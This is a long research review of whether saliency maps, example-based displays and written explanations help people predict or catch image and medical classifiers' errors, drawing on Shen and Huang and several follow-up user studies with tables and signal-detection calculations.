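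The way He and colleagues produced their normal explanations raises a separate concern for anyone who wants to use explanations to find errors. Their method gives each item, and each pair of items, a coefficient for its influence on the dose. It chooses the set of coefficients, α, that minimises

mismatch(α) + Σₖ λₖCₖ(α)

The mismatch is how badly the coefficients reproduce the dosing model's behaviour when some of its inputs change. Each Cₖ is a penalty for breaking a medical rule, and λₖ is its weight. The rules discourage, for example, explanations in which a fall in blood glucose is a reason for more insulin, or those that overemphasise missing records.

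These penalties made the explanations look better to experts, who judged 74.3% of the items fully correct, up from 52.5%. But the penalties change only the explanations, not the dosing model. If the model gives too much weight to missing records, doctors need to know that, and the penalties may hide it. A similar rule that kept pneumonia heat maps inside the lungs would have removed the only visible sign that the Michigan model was detecting age.

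### Clinicians' opinions and their decisions

Much of the other research on medical explanations asks clinicians what they think of the explanations. The review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* found that explanations were associated with greater trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. Greater trust would help if doctors were rejecting too much correct advice, but it is harmful when the diagnosis is wrong.

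In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. They found that heat maps and similar methods often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effects on decisions and automation bias were less clear. Several studies had more promising results with explanations based on similar examples or on recognisable medical concepts, although examples worked no better than boxes in the experiment by Prinster and colleagues. Ud Din and colleagues call the research "methodologically fragile" and treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

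Different explanations may also expose different mistakes. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about a system that stages cancer, or works out how far it has spread. One type of explanation let the radiologists check individual lesions and so find local errors, but did not let them evaluate how the system had reached the overall stage.

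## Crowd workers guessing a classifier's wrong label

In Shen and Huang's experiments, crowd workers knew that a classifier had mislabelled a picture and had to guess which wrong label it had given. Unlike a clinician who sees a suggested diagnosis and a heat map, they had no suggestion to accept or reject. Shen and Huang reasoned that if heat maps explain how a classifier works, people who see them should guess better.

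### The task and the two experiments

The five options for each picture consisted of the label the classifier had given and four others picked at random from the rest of ImageNet's labels.

Some tasks also showed five heat maps: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad and three from ExtremalPerturb. A short text explained each map. The maps stayed on the screen while the worker guessed, so a map that pointed to the answer could have helped directly.

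Shen and Huang call the workers who saw maps the "control group", a term that normally means the people who do not get the thing being tested. Their results tables make the direction of the finding clear, but someone who read only the description of the method could easily report it backwards.

The workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, earned five cents per picture and had each completed at least 3,000 approved tasks. In the first experiment, Shen and Huang divided 200 mislabelled pictures into two sets of 100 and showed maps with only one set. Nine workers guessed the classifier's wrong label for each picture. They were right 73% of the time with maps and 81% without.

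The second experiment used 200 new pictures. For each picture, five workers guessed the classifier's wrong label with maps and five others guessed it without. Nobody could work in both groups. Accuracy was 63% with maps and 73% without.

The result is more convincing because the drop appeared in two experiments with different weaknesses, and neither weakness alone can easily explain both drops. The first experiment used different pictures for the two kinds of task, but 36 of the 45 workers did both kinds, so differences between people are unlikely to explain much of the gap. The second used the same pictures with different people.

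Shen and Huang did not assign workers to groups at random. Workers on the site choose their own tasks, and people willing to study five maps for five cents may not be typical. In the second experiment, 42 people made the 1,000 guesses with maps, about 24 each, and 63 people made the 1,000 guesses without them, about 16 each. The significance test compared pictures and did not account for differences between workers.

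The effect of chance in who took part depends on how evenly the workers shared the tasks. If their individual accuracy typically varied by 15 percentage points and everyone did an equal share, chance would typically shift the gap between the groups by about 3 points. If ten workers in each group made nearly all the guesses, the shift would be almost 7 points, and a gap of ten points would be less surprising.

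Accuracy without maps also differed between the experiments, at 81% and 73%, although the task was the same. Using different pictures and workers can therefore change accuracy about as much as the maps did, so the direction of the maps' effect is better established than its size.

### Which errors became harder to guess

Shen and Huang also sorted the pictures by the apparent reason for the classifier's mistake, using five categories developed by inspecting 1,000 errors. Sometimes the classifier seemed to have used only part of the object, as when it labelled a restaurant a rickshaw, perhaps because its dome resembles a rickshaw's canopy. Sometimes it named a different object in the picture. In look-alike errors, it confused two similar-looking things. Background errors came from associations in the training pictures, as when the classifier gave the label "shower curtain" to a bathroom without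 one. In a few cases ImageNet's label was probably wrong, so the classifier may have been right.

These categories are judgements made by eye, and nobody can be sure that a given mistake had the cause Shen and Huang assigned to it. The results for the first experiment were:

| Apparent reason for the error | With maps | Pictures | Without maps | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the object | 77% | 29 | 76% | 25 |
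| Another object | 83% | 23 | 77% | 10 |
| Look-alike | 71% | 28 | 87% | 47 |
| Background | 54% | 15 | 75% | 12 |
| Wrong ImageNet label | 71% | 5 | 78% | 6 |
| All | 73% | 100 | 81% | 100 |

The workers without maps had many more look-alike errors, which were the easiest kind to guess without maps. Part of their advantage could therefore have come from easier pictures. To check, one can give both groups the same mix of errors and see what gap remains. With the mix that the maps group had, the gap in percentage points is

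0.29 × (76 − 77) + 0.23 × (77 − 83) + 0.28 × (87 − 71) + 0.15 × (75 − 54) + 0.05 × (78 − 71) ≈ 6.3

The same calculation with the other group's mix gives 9.6 points. The actual gap was about 8 points, so the uneven mix does not explain the drop. The second experiment also rules out differences in difficulty between pictures within a category, because it used the same pictures for both groups.

| Apparent reason for the error | Pictures | With maps | Without maps | Points added to the drop |
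|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% | −1.1 |
| Another object | 20 | 74% | 71% | −0.3 |
| Look-alike | 112 | 66% | 84% | 10.1 |
| Background | 18 | 41% | 59% | 1.6 |
| Wrong ImageNet label | 6 | 67% | 77% | 0.3 |
| All | 200 | 63% | 73% | 10.6 |

The last column shows each category's share of the pictures multiplied by its fall in accuracy. For look-alike errors, that is 112/200 × 18, or about 10.1 of the 10.6 points lost. Background errors and wrong ImageNet labels added to the loss, but small gains on two other kinds of error offset most of that.

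Look-alike errors dominate the results because they were so common. Maps reduced accuracy on background errors just as much, by 18 points in the second experiment and 21 in the first. But the second experiment had only 18 pictures with background errors, which gave 90 guesses per group. About 37 of those guesses were right with maps and 53 without. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant for both kinds of error in both experiments.

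When the wrong label described another object in the picture or was based on only part of an object, workers did slightly better with maps in both experiments. None of these gains was significant, so they could be due to chance. A real gain would be plausible, though, because a map that highlights the second object in a picture nearly reveals the answer.

### How far resemblance alone can take a worker

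Workers without maps did about four times as well as chance, even though they had no information about the classifier. The random options probably explain much of this. Suppose a classifier mistakes a violin for a cello, and the options are cello, teapot, lawnmower, volcano and goldfish. A worker can choose correctly by picking the one that looks most like a violin, without thinking about how classifiers work.

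Experiments on pictures designed to fool classifiers support this explanation. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people abstract patterns that a classifier had confidently labelled as familiar objects. When people had to choose between the classifier's label and a random one, they picked the classifier's 74% of the time (chance was 50%). They saw no heat maps or other explanations.

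Zhou and Firestone take such results as a sign that people have good intuitions about machine errors. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and found a simpler explanation, that people were making ordinary judgements of resemblance. People who chose from 48 labels and had to "think like a machine" agreed with the classifier on 10.1% of the patterns. In another version, people chose from the same labels but only had to say what the picture was, and they agreed on 10.0%, so thinking about the machine seems to have added nothing.

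Dujmović and colleagues then took ten of the patterns, offered four labels for each, and varied the wrong ones. When the three wrong labels were random, people picked the classifier's label 49.8% of the time. When all four labels matched some visible feature of the pattern, such as an orange curve that could suggest a volcano, a lighter or a table lamp, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance.

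These patterns are far stranger than ordinary photographs, so the fall may be a different size for photographs. But the same weakness probably affects Shen and Huang's task, particularly for look-alike errors, where the classifier's answer resembles the picture by definition. Their score may measure how well people spot a resemblance more than how well they understand the classifier. If so, the 18-point fall on look-alike errors could mean that the maps interfered with a comparison workers were already making well, rather than that the maps gave workers a worse idea of how the classifier works.

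Shen and Huang did not try a test with look-alike options. Such a test would be harder to pass by resemblance alone, and maps could help more.

### Three hypotheses about the maps

Shen and Huang offer three possible reasons why the maps did not help. The methods that produce the maps may not be good enough, for example because they represent the classifier inaccurately. Heat maps may be a poor way to show people what they need to know. Or the methods may work especially badly on pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

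The idea that inaccurate maps are to blame is hard to test with real classifiers, because nobody knows exactly what a correct map would look like. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided the problem by simulating both the data and the AI. They gave 200 people line graphs with highlighted stretches and asked which of two classes the AI would choose. Depending on which of four groups a person was in, the highlights overlapped 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% with the part of the graph that decided the answer. Everyone had 20 practice trials with feedback, followed by 20 without.

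People predicted the AI less accurately when the overlap was 70% or 55% than when it was complete. So inaccurate highlighting can make people's predictions worse, at least on graphs, where they can't rely on common sense instead. But even with perfect highlights, only some participants did much better than chance, so better maps alone would probably not have made most of Shen and Huang's workers good at the task.

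Studies with real classifiers also give little reason to expect more accurate maps to be enough. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), 166 people estimated a classifier's accuracy from one of three kinds of map. Those who saw Grad-CAM maps did best, although another method scored best on mathematical tests of map quality. The study had no group without maps, so it doesn't show whether any of the maps were better than nothing.

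In the largest study of the format, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022), 1,150 crowd workers tried to learn to predict a classifier's answers. In each of three rounds, a worker studied five pictures with the classifier's label for each, with or without a heat map, and then predicted which of two labels it would give each of seven new pictures. Workers never saw maps during the test, so a map could help only by teaching them something general about the classifier.

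Colin and colleagues used three pairs of labels. One classifier told huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow or grass. Another told apart the leaves of two plant families, which is very difficult for a beginner. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the fox pictures in the experiment were ones it had got wrong. The averages over the three tests, for the two methods that Shen and Huang also used, were:

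| Task | No map | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 82% | 74% |
| Two leaf families | 75% | 83% | 85% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 54% | 56% |

Grad-CAM greatly helped participants discover that the first classifier relied on the background. With the foxes, none of the six methods Colin and colleagues tested made a significant difference. Most averages were slightly lower with maps, which is compatible with no effect or a small amount of harm. The fox result is the closest to Shen and Huang's because it also concerns mistakes by a classifier trained on ImageNet.

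Colin and colleagues checked whether the fox maps were less faithful to the classifier or more visually complex than the others, but neither explained the failure. The fox maps did differ in that the highlighted areas of the two kinds of fox looked very alike. The researchers say a map shows where the classifier looked but not what it saw there. For example, a map can show that the classifier used the ears, but not whether their shape, width or colour mattered.

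This supports the idea that the format is the problem, and it fits Shen and Huang's look-alike errors well. If a classifier mistakes a violin for a cello, an accurate map will highlight the violin, which the worker was already looking at. Even with 1,150 participants, though, the evidence for the general rule is limited because it comes from comparing only three pairs of labels, and the foxes differed from the other pairs in more than one way.

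Explanations that supply the missing "what" should help if its absence is the whole problem. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *VisionLogic* with 465 people and a similar procedure. Their method finds the internal features that a classifier used for a picture, then blurs parts of the picture to find the areas those features depend on. A person can compare these areas across many pictures to recognise a concept such as "fox ears". The researchers compared their method with two older concept-based methods.

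The new method raised average accuracy on huskies and wolves from 68% to 85%. On the foxes, people did best with no explanation, at 86%, and their accuracy with the three concept methods was between 92% and 98% of that level. Geng and colleagues used different pictures from the earlier study, and their fox task was much easier, which left less room for improvement. Even so, concepts did not help on the foxes, the one case that concerned the classifier's failures, and this counts against the view that a richer format would be enough.

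The remaining hypothesis, that the mapping methods work badly when the classifier is wrong, is the least tested. Shen and Huang used only mislabelled pictures, so they could not compare their maps with maps for correct labels. Colin and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers in the fox task but did not report whether the maps were worse for the wrong answers.

All three hypotheses also fail to explain why seeing the maps made workers do worse. They explain why maps might be useless, but workers could have ignored useless maps and scored as well as everyone else.

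Because all five maps appeared together, nobody can tell whether one of them made the workers' guesses worse, whether the maps confused workers by disagreeing, or whether five were too many. Shen and Huang acknowledge that the maps may have interfered with one another. They also note that 200 pictures is a small sample of the more than 10,000 that classifiers get wrong in ImageNet's validation set alone. Some workers may have misunderstood the pictures or the options, they add, and the result may not extend beyond image classification.

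### Expecting an error and knowing which one

Other researchers have found that maps make people better at predicting a classifier's mistakes, which seems to contradict Shen and Huang. The most detailed case is *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021), in which 631 people each saw about 150 ImageNet pictures and predicted which of two labels a classifier had given. One picture showed a barn with a weathervane, and the options were "barn" and "flagpole". The classifier's label was "flagpole", and the map showed that this label depended more on the weathervane than on the building.

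Participants knew that the classifier sometimes made mistakes but not when. Without explanations, they mostly assumed that it would give the answer they would have given themselves, a habit that Yang and colleagues call belief projection. Some participants had both heat maps and example pictures of each label, chosen to be helpful:

| Predictions that matched the classifier | No explanation | Maps and examples |
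|---|---|---|
| Classifier was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

An analysis of all the groups linked the maps to better prediction of errors, while examples made no significant difference. But the maps also made people worse at predicting correct answers. If a prediction of "error" is treated as the signal, the figures in the table give a d′ of about 0.60 without explanations and 0.65 with them, so people's ability to tell errors from correct answers hardly changed. The criterion moved more, from 0.75 to 0.48, which means people had mainly become more willing to predict that the classifier was wrong.

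This helped in the experiment because the classifier was wrong about two-thirds of the pictures. If the classifier were right 79% of the time, like Shen and Huang's, the same rates would give overall accuracy of about 74% without explanations and 72% with them.

The two studies are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the hard part was suspecting an error. A participant who knew that the classifier had mislabelled the barn would have needed no further help, because "flagpole" was the only other option. Shen and Huang told their workers at the start that the classifier was wrong, so the maps could not help by raising suspicion, and the workers still had to work out which of several wrong labels it had given.

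In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants predicted a classifier's results significantly better when they saw saliency maps, but even with the maps they were right only 60.7% of the time.

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heat maps, 47 of which included a comparison without maps. Of those 47, 55% found a benefit in at least one comparison, 30% found harm in at least one, and 70% found no effect in at least one. Where people had to predict an AI's output, no study reported consistent benefits. Two found that maps did not help, Shen and Huang found that they were harmful, and the others found that the effect depended on the circumstances.

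Müller argues that maps help when people need to know which part of an image the classifier used. They should therefore reveal when a classifier relies on the background, as they did with the huskies and wolves, but not help people distinguish classes that look alike. Most of the evidence fits this, including the slight gains in Shen and Huang's data when the classifier had labelled another object.

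Background errors are the exception. Workers who saw maps did much worse on them in both experiments, although maps should have been most useful there. One possible reason is that Colin and colleagues showed people the same bias in picture after picture, so they could learn the rule and apply it, while Shen and Huang's workers saw a different mistake each time. Workers who see a map highlighting bathroom tiles may realize that the classifier used the room, but they still have to work out that rooms like this one usually contain a shower curtain.

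None of these later studies repeats Shen and Huang's task, in which people know the label is wrong and try to pick it out from random alternatives. The evidence that maps make people worse at this task still comes from a single paper, with 150 workers and 400 pictures.

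## People judging whether a displayed image label is right

Shen and Huang's workers never saw the classifier's answer, so their result doesn't show whether heat maps help people who do see it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* by showing people a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence score, and asking whether the label was right.

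### Everyday objects and dog breeds

The experiment had 320 online participants with no special training. 161 checked labels on ImageNet pictures, and 159 checked labels on pictures from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds. The dog labels are much harder to check because few people can tell a curly-coated retriever from an Irish water spaniel, while most can recognise an ImageNet object such as a teapot.

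Each participant used one kind of display throughout. One group saw only the label and the confidence score. Two groups also saw a heat map, from either Grad-CAM or ExtremalPerturb. Another group saw a map from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a photograph without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training pictures with the same label that were most similar to the photograph, as measured by the classifier's internal features.

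Before each question, participants read a short definition of the label and saw three typical pictures of it, so they did not need to know the word already. They practised on five pictures with feedback and then answered 40 questions. Ten of these had obvious answers, and the researchers used them to exclude people who were not paying attention.

The classifier labeled 73% of ImageNet pictures correctly, but the researchers chose pictures so that only a third of the labels in the experiment were correct. Another third were wrong labels on ordinary photographs, and the rest were wrong labels on adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier fail. In the table, the "all" column includes the adversarial images, and the other columns cover only ordinary photographs.

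| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet, all judged correctly | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Dogs, all judged correctly | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 85.6% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 89.1% | 59.4% | 60.6% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| ExtremalPerturb map | 73.9% | 86.7% | 60.3% | 56.7% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
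| Map of the eye-catching object | 72.1% | 83.8% | 60.4% | 61.7% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1% | 89.3% | 63.3% | 57.2% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

For images of everyday objects, heat maps barely changed how many errors people caught. Each figure for right or wrong labels comes from roughly 300 answers, so gaps of one or two points mean little. People caught as many errors with the map that ignored the classifier as with the real ones, which suggests that they were catching errors by looking at the photograph.

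The same kind of map was harmful when people had to predict a classifier's answers. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* used this task, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study of this design in which uninformative maps made people's predictions worse. People can check a label by ignoring the map and looking for the teapot, but to predict an answer they have to rely on what the map implies about the classifier.

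People who do not know the breeds have less knowledge to check a label against. They caught 32.5% of the wrong dog labels with ExtremalPerturb maps, compared with 41.7% without. Their overall accuracy, including the adversarial images, was also significantly lower with the maps. Calculated from the percentages in the table, d′ fell from about 0.47 to 0.35 and the criterion from −0.44 to −0.63. If only their willingness to accept labels had changed, they would have caught about 37%. So a little over half of the drop came from accepting labels more readily, and the rest from a poorer ability to tell right labels from wrong ones.

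With Grad-CAM maps, the share of wrong dog labels that people caught fell by only two percentage points, which could easily be chance. The harm therefore depends on the map as well as the task, although Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen found no significant difference in overall accuracy between the two methods.

People did worst when the classifier was confidently wrong. With only the label and score, they caught 43% of these errors on ImageNet and 26% on the dog images. With ExtremalPerturb maps, they caught 37% and 15%. But a few of the labels counted as errors may have been correct. The researchers reviewed medium-confidence images that people had misjudged when given similar images as an aid, and found that about 63% had debatable official labels.

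### Higher accuracy with fewer errors caught

When two-thirds of the labels in a set are wrong, people who tend to reject labels score much better than they would in normal use. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen therefore also weighted their results on ordinary photographs to match how often the classifier is right, and how confident it is, across the full collections.

On ImageNet, accuracy was 84.8% for people who saw only the label and score, and 88.8% for those who also saw Grad-CAM heat maps, which gave the best results of the heat maps tested. The improvement came from accepting more of the right labels. People with Grad-CAM caught about the same share of errors as people without a map, at 78% versus 79% when the classifier's confidence was low, 60% versus 59% when it was middling, and 40% versus 43% when it was high.

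The dogs show the difference even more clearly. With the realistic mix, people who saw similar pictures had the highest accuracy of any group, at 82.9%. They also did better than a simple rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence score, which was right 81.1% of the time. Yet they caught fewer errors than people with no pictures at every level of confidence:

| Classifier's confidence in its wrong dog label | Errors caught with label and score only | Errors caught with similar pictures |
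|---|---|---|
| Low | 67% | 56% |
| Middling | 33% | 25% |
| High | 26% | 19% |

A developer who chose the display with the best overall accuracy would have chosen one that led people to accept more wrong labels. About 71% of the dog pictures were labeled correctly with high confidence, and on those, showing similar pictures raised acceptance of the label from 87% to 97%. That gain outweighed the loss of accuracy on the wrong labels, which were much rarer.

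### Similar pictures and matched parts

Similar pictures worked better on everyday objects than on dogs. In one example, the classifier labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet". Three pictures of lorikeets gave people good evidence against the label, because lorikeets have a distinctive colouring that bee-eaters lack. A heat map over the bird doesn't provide that comparison. On dogs, the similar pictures often showed a breed almost identical to the correct one, and people with no expertise took the resemblance as confirmation of the label.

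The advantage over Grad-CAM heat maps on ImageNet was statistically significant, but Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen report no significant advantage over showing nothing extra. In the earlier review of heat-map experiments, Müller also found that alternatives or extensions beat plain heat maps in 76% of the 25 studies that compared them. That figure counts studies regardless of quality, and it does not distinguish between people catching more errors and people accepting labels more readily.

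Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen tested 11 machine-learning researchers, all familiar with the kind of explanation they were given. The five shown Grad-CAM heat maps judged 68.0% of labels correctly, and the six shown similar pictures judged 76.7% correctly. The groups were very small, and no experts worked without an explanation. The labels on the adversarial images were all wrong, so the results on those images can be used to compare how well the groups caught errors. The Grad-CAM group rejected 32 of 46 of these labels (70%) and the other group 47 of 64 (73%), so most of the second group's apparent advantage came from the other images.

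A viewer shown only similar pictures has to work out which resemblances mattered. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built classifiers that show which parts of the pictures were matched. Their method first finds the 50 training pictures most similar overall to the new one. It then divides each picture into a grid of 49 parts, matches parts of the new picture with parts of the training pictures, and ranks the training pictures again by the five most important matches. The classifier chooses the most common label among the top 20. Viewers see up to five of those pictures with the matched parts in boxes, so they can tell whether the classifier compared a beak with a beak or sky with sky.

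The researchers tested these displays with 354 people on ImageNet and 355 on a set of 200 bird species, about 60 people per display. Half of the labels were right. The table gives results for the version that did best on birds. Some figures in the table are calculated from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates in the paper.

| Shown with the label and confidence score | ImageNet, right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Birds, right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected |
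|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 92.0% | 71.1% | 89.9% | 41.2% |
| Similar pictures | 95.4% | 56.2% | 96.3% | 33.2% |
| Pictures with matched parts in boxes | 94.7% | 59.7% | 86.0% | 53.5% |
| The same display without boxes | 96.5% | 58.6% | 92.7% | 38.8% |

People shown the boxes caught more than half of the errors on birds, the best result for any display in the experiment, while people shown no explanation caught the most errors on everyday objects. But the classifiers made different mistakes, so the groups in the first three rows judged different labels, and some mistakes may have been easier to spot than others.

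The last two rows are a fairer comparison because both displays come from the same classifier. On birds, adding the boxes raised the share of errors caught from about 39% to 53%, but also lowered acceptance of right labels from about 93% to 86%. These rates give a d′ of 1.17 with or without the boxes, while the criterion moves from −0.87 to −0.50. By this rough calculation, the boxes made people more willing to reject labels without making them better at telling which labels were wrong.

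This may be because, as Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen suggest, the boxes sometimes reveal that the classifier matched background or other uninformative parts, which makes people doubt it. But a classifier can use such parts and still be right, so people also reject some correct labels.

Whether the boxes are worth using depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong label compared with rejecting a right one. Suppose the classifier labeled 85 of 100 birds correctly, which is close to its actual accuracy. At these rates, people with the boxes would catch about eight of the 15 errors instead of six, but would reject about 12 right labels instead of six. Their overall accuracy would fall from about 85% to 81%.

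### When people can see the map but not the label

A person shown the label "teapot" may be able to check it against the image without using the explanation. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) hid the label names to find out how much people could learn from the explanation itself. Across 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each, they tested Grad-CAM and three classifiers designed to be easier to interpret. BagNet adds up evidence from small areas of the image. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with parts of training pictures.

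In one task, workers saw a photograph with one explanation and judged whether the classifier's unnamed prediction was right:

| Explanation | Birds, right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Everyday objects, right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 66.0% | 64.4% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
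| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | Not tested | Not tested |

Workers believed most of the wrong predictions with every kind of explanation. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations lead people to trust predictions even when they are wrong. The results don't establish that explanations cause this trust, because no group judged predictions without explanations. Such a group would have had no basis for judging them, since the names were hidden. In the dog experiment, people who had no visual explanation accepted 58% of the wrong labels, which is within the range of this table.

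The table is better evidence that the explanations contained little workers could use to detect errors. For Grad-CAM on birds, workers' belief in right and wrong predictions differed by only five points, a d′ of about 0.15.

In another task, workers saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible bird species at once. The maps gave them some idea of which species the classifier had chosen but almost none of whether it was right. Workers picked the map for the correct species 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, which is about what they would get by guessing. When asked instead which species the classifier had chosen, they identified its wrong choice 53.6% of the time.

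Workers nevertheless valued the explanations. To give them up, they wanted a classifier 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, depending on how risky its use would be.

### Scores that do not predict usefulness

Researchers often rate heat maps automatically, because experiments with people are slow. A common method compares the map with a box that someone has drawn around the object. The pointing game counts a map as correct if its brightest point lies inside the box. Another score, intersection over union, also penalises a map for covering too much:

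IoU = area covered by both map and box / area covered by either

Scores range from zero for a map that misses the box entirely to one for a map that fits it exactly. A third test counts a map as correct if a box drawn around its bright area has an IoU above 0.5 with the human's box.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen compared all three scores with how accurately people judged the same pictures. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22, so even the best score accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy between pictures. For ExtremalPerturb on ImageNet, and for both methods on dogs, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Kim and colleagues also found almost no relationship between such scores and workers' confidence in a prediction.

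People often judged a label correctly even when the map missed the object. Baer and colleagues suggest this is because participants could recognise the object themselves. If so, a better-placed map would help them little.

The scores have a more basic problem when the task is to catch errors. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen could calculate them only for correctly labeled pictures, because the boxes mark the correct object. A map for the wrong label "lorikeet" may highlight exactly where the bee-eater is, and a high score for its position would not show whether the label was right.

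Recent work on chest X-rays supports a similar point without human participants. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) measured how strongly each saliency map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest. They then tested whether this measure helped a program detect errors among more than 300,000 decisions from each of two classifiers. They scored detection by the area under the curve, the chance that the program rates a random error as more suspicious than a random correct answer. Adding the map measure to the classifier's confidence never raised this score by more than 0.011.

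For one classifier, the relationship even reversed between hospitals, so the same pattern suggested a correct answer at one and an error at another. A person might notice something in a map that this single measure leaves out. But if the area a map highlights is such a poor indicator of whether the label is right, training people to look for well-placed maps is unlikely to help them much.

### A map built to give away the answer

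Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested how much a better map could help by making an artificial one, which they called an oracle. They drew its highlights according to rules that pointed to the correct answer, rather than to explain a real classifier's calculations.

Their tasks differed from label checking. In one, participants compared two classifiers meant to detect buses and trains. One classifier worked properly, but the researchers had trained the other on mislabelled pictures, so it had learned to detect cars, vans and trucks. Participants studied 32 examples with each classifier's answers, then answered 12 questions about which classifier was more likely to be right about a particular picture and three about which one they would install at a station.

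When a classifier reported a bus or train, the oracle highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangular area if there was no vehicle. Otherwise, it highlighted some other object. If both classifiers gave the same answer, the more confident one's highlight was brighter. Participants also saw a map of the difference between the two classifiers' highlights, which always indicated the right choice for that picture. Nobody told them the rules, so they had to work out what the highlights meant from the examples.

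In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a classifier's answer. Here, the oracle gave strong hints, but they were not always enough to determine the answer.

The 43 participants had some experience of machine learning. The researchers excluded one and divided the rest into seven groups of about six.

| Map | Choosing the better classifier | Predicting the effect of blur |
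|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| Oracle, in the examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, in the examples and the test | 75.6% | 68.1% |
| SmoothGrad, in the examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, in the examples and the test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, in the examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, in the examples and the test | 66.7% | 58.3% |

None of the maps made a statistically significant difference, but the groups were too small for this to be good evidence that the oracle was useless. With the oracle available during the test, people chose the better classifier on 68 of 90 questions, compared with 61 of 90 without a map. If we treat every answer as independent, these results are compatible with anything from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 21.

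Someone who understood the oracle could have answered all 12 questions about individual pictures correctly, and would have scored 80% even with all three general questions wrong. The group averaged 75.6%, so people were missing answers that were on the screen.

People must also work out what a map means, so poor maps cannot be the whole problem. Participants' descriptions of the classifiers support this. Five of the 12 people who saw the oracle noticed how the classifiers differed in their response to cars, compared with one of the six who saw no map and three of the 24 who saw real maps. But others found patterns that were not in the rules, including one who thought that a classifier looked for "smooth lines". Noticing a general tendency did not reliably help people judge a particular picture.

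Baer and colleagues found something similar in their experiment with artificial graphs, where some people still did little better than chance when the highlighting was perfect. Neither study tested label checking. An oracle for that task would have to reveal whether the label was right, which a plain warning would do more simply.

### Written reasons and other recent displays

The classifiers in these earlier experiments could only choose a label from a list. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can also produce written explanations, but these may describe something that is not in the picture.

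*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared several kinds of support, including written explanations, highlighted images and the AI's probability for each possible answer. On visual reasoning problems, most of the improvement came from simply seeing the AI's answer. The extra information made no significant difference, although people who saw the probabilities were the most accurate and recovered best from the AI's errors. On logic problems in words, written explanations worked best. Written explanations therefore seem more useful when the problem is itself verbal, and the 2021 and 2022 results on images still look broadly right.

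Incorrect explanations can also lower people's accuracy, as they did in experiments that Baer and colleagues describe, in one case especially among non-experts. In another experiment, on architectural styles, people given incorrect written explanations later did worse when working alone.

People who can't see the image are especially vulnerable to plausible mistakes. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation because blind and partially sighted people use AI models to describe their surroundings. In one example, the model was asked what time of day a photograph showed, and it answered "noon" when the right answer was "afternoon". It cited the shadows and a clock on a building but never mentioned the time on the clock.

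The researchers gave each explanation two scores. For visual fidelity, an AI model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image and then answers them by looking at it:

visual fidelity = questions answered yes / all questions

Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives. A language model estimates how strongly the explanation implies each possible answer, with the answers themselves masked in the text:

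contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all answers

The "noon" explanation scored 0.50 for fidelity because half of its details were confirmed, and 0.57 for contrastiveness because it supported "afternoon" nearly as well as "noon". Their product is about 0.29, which is low enough to be a clear warning.

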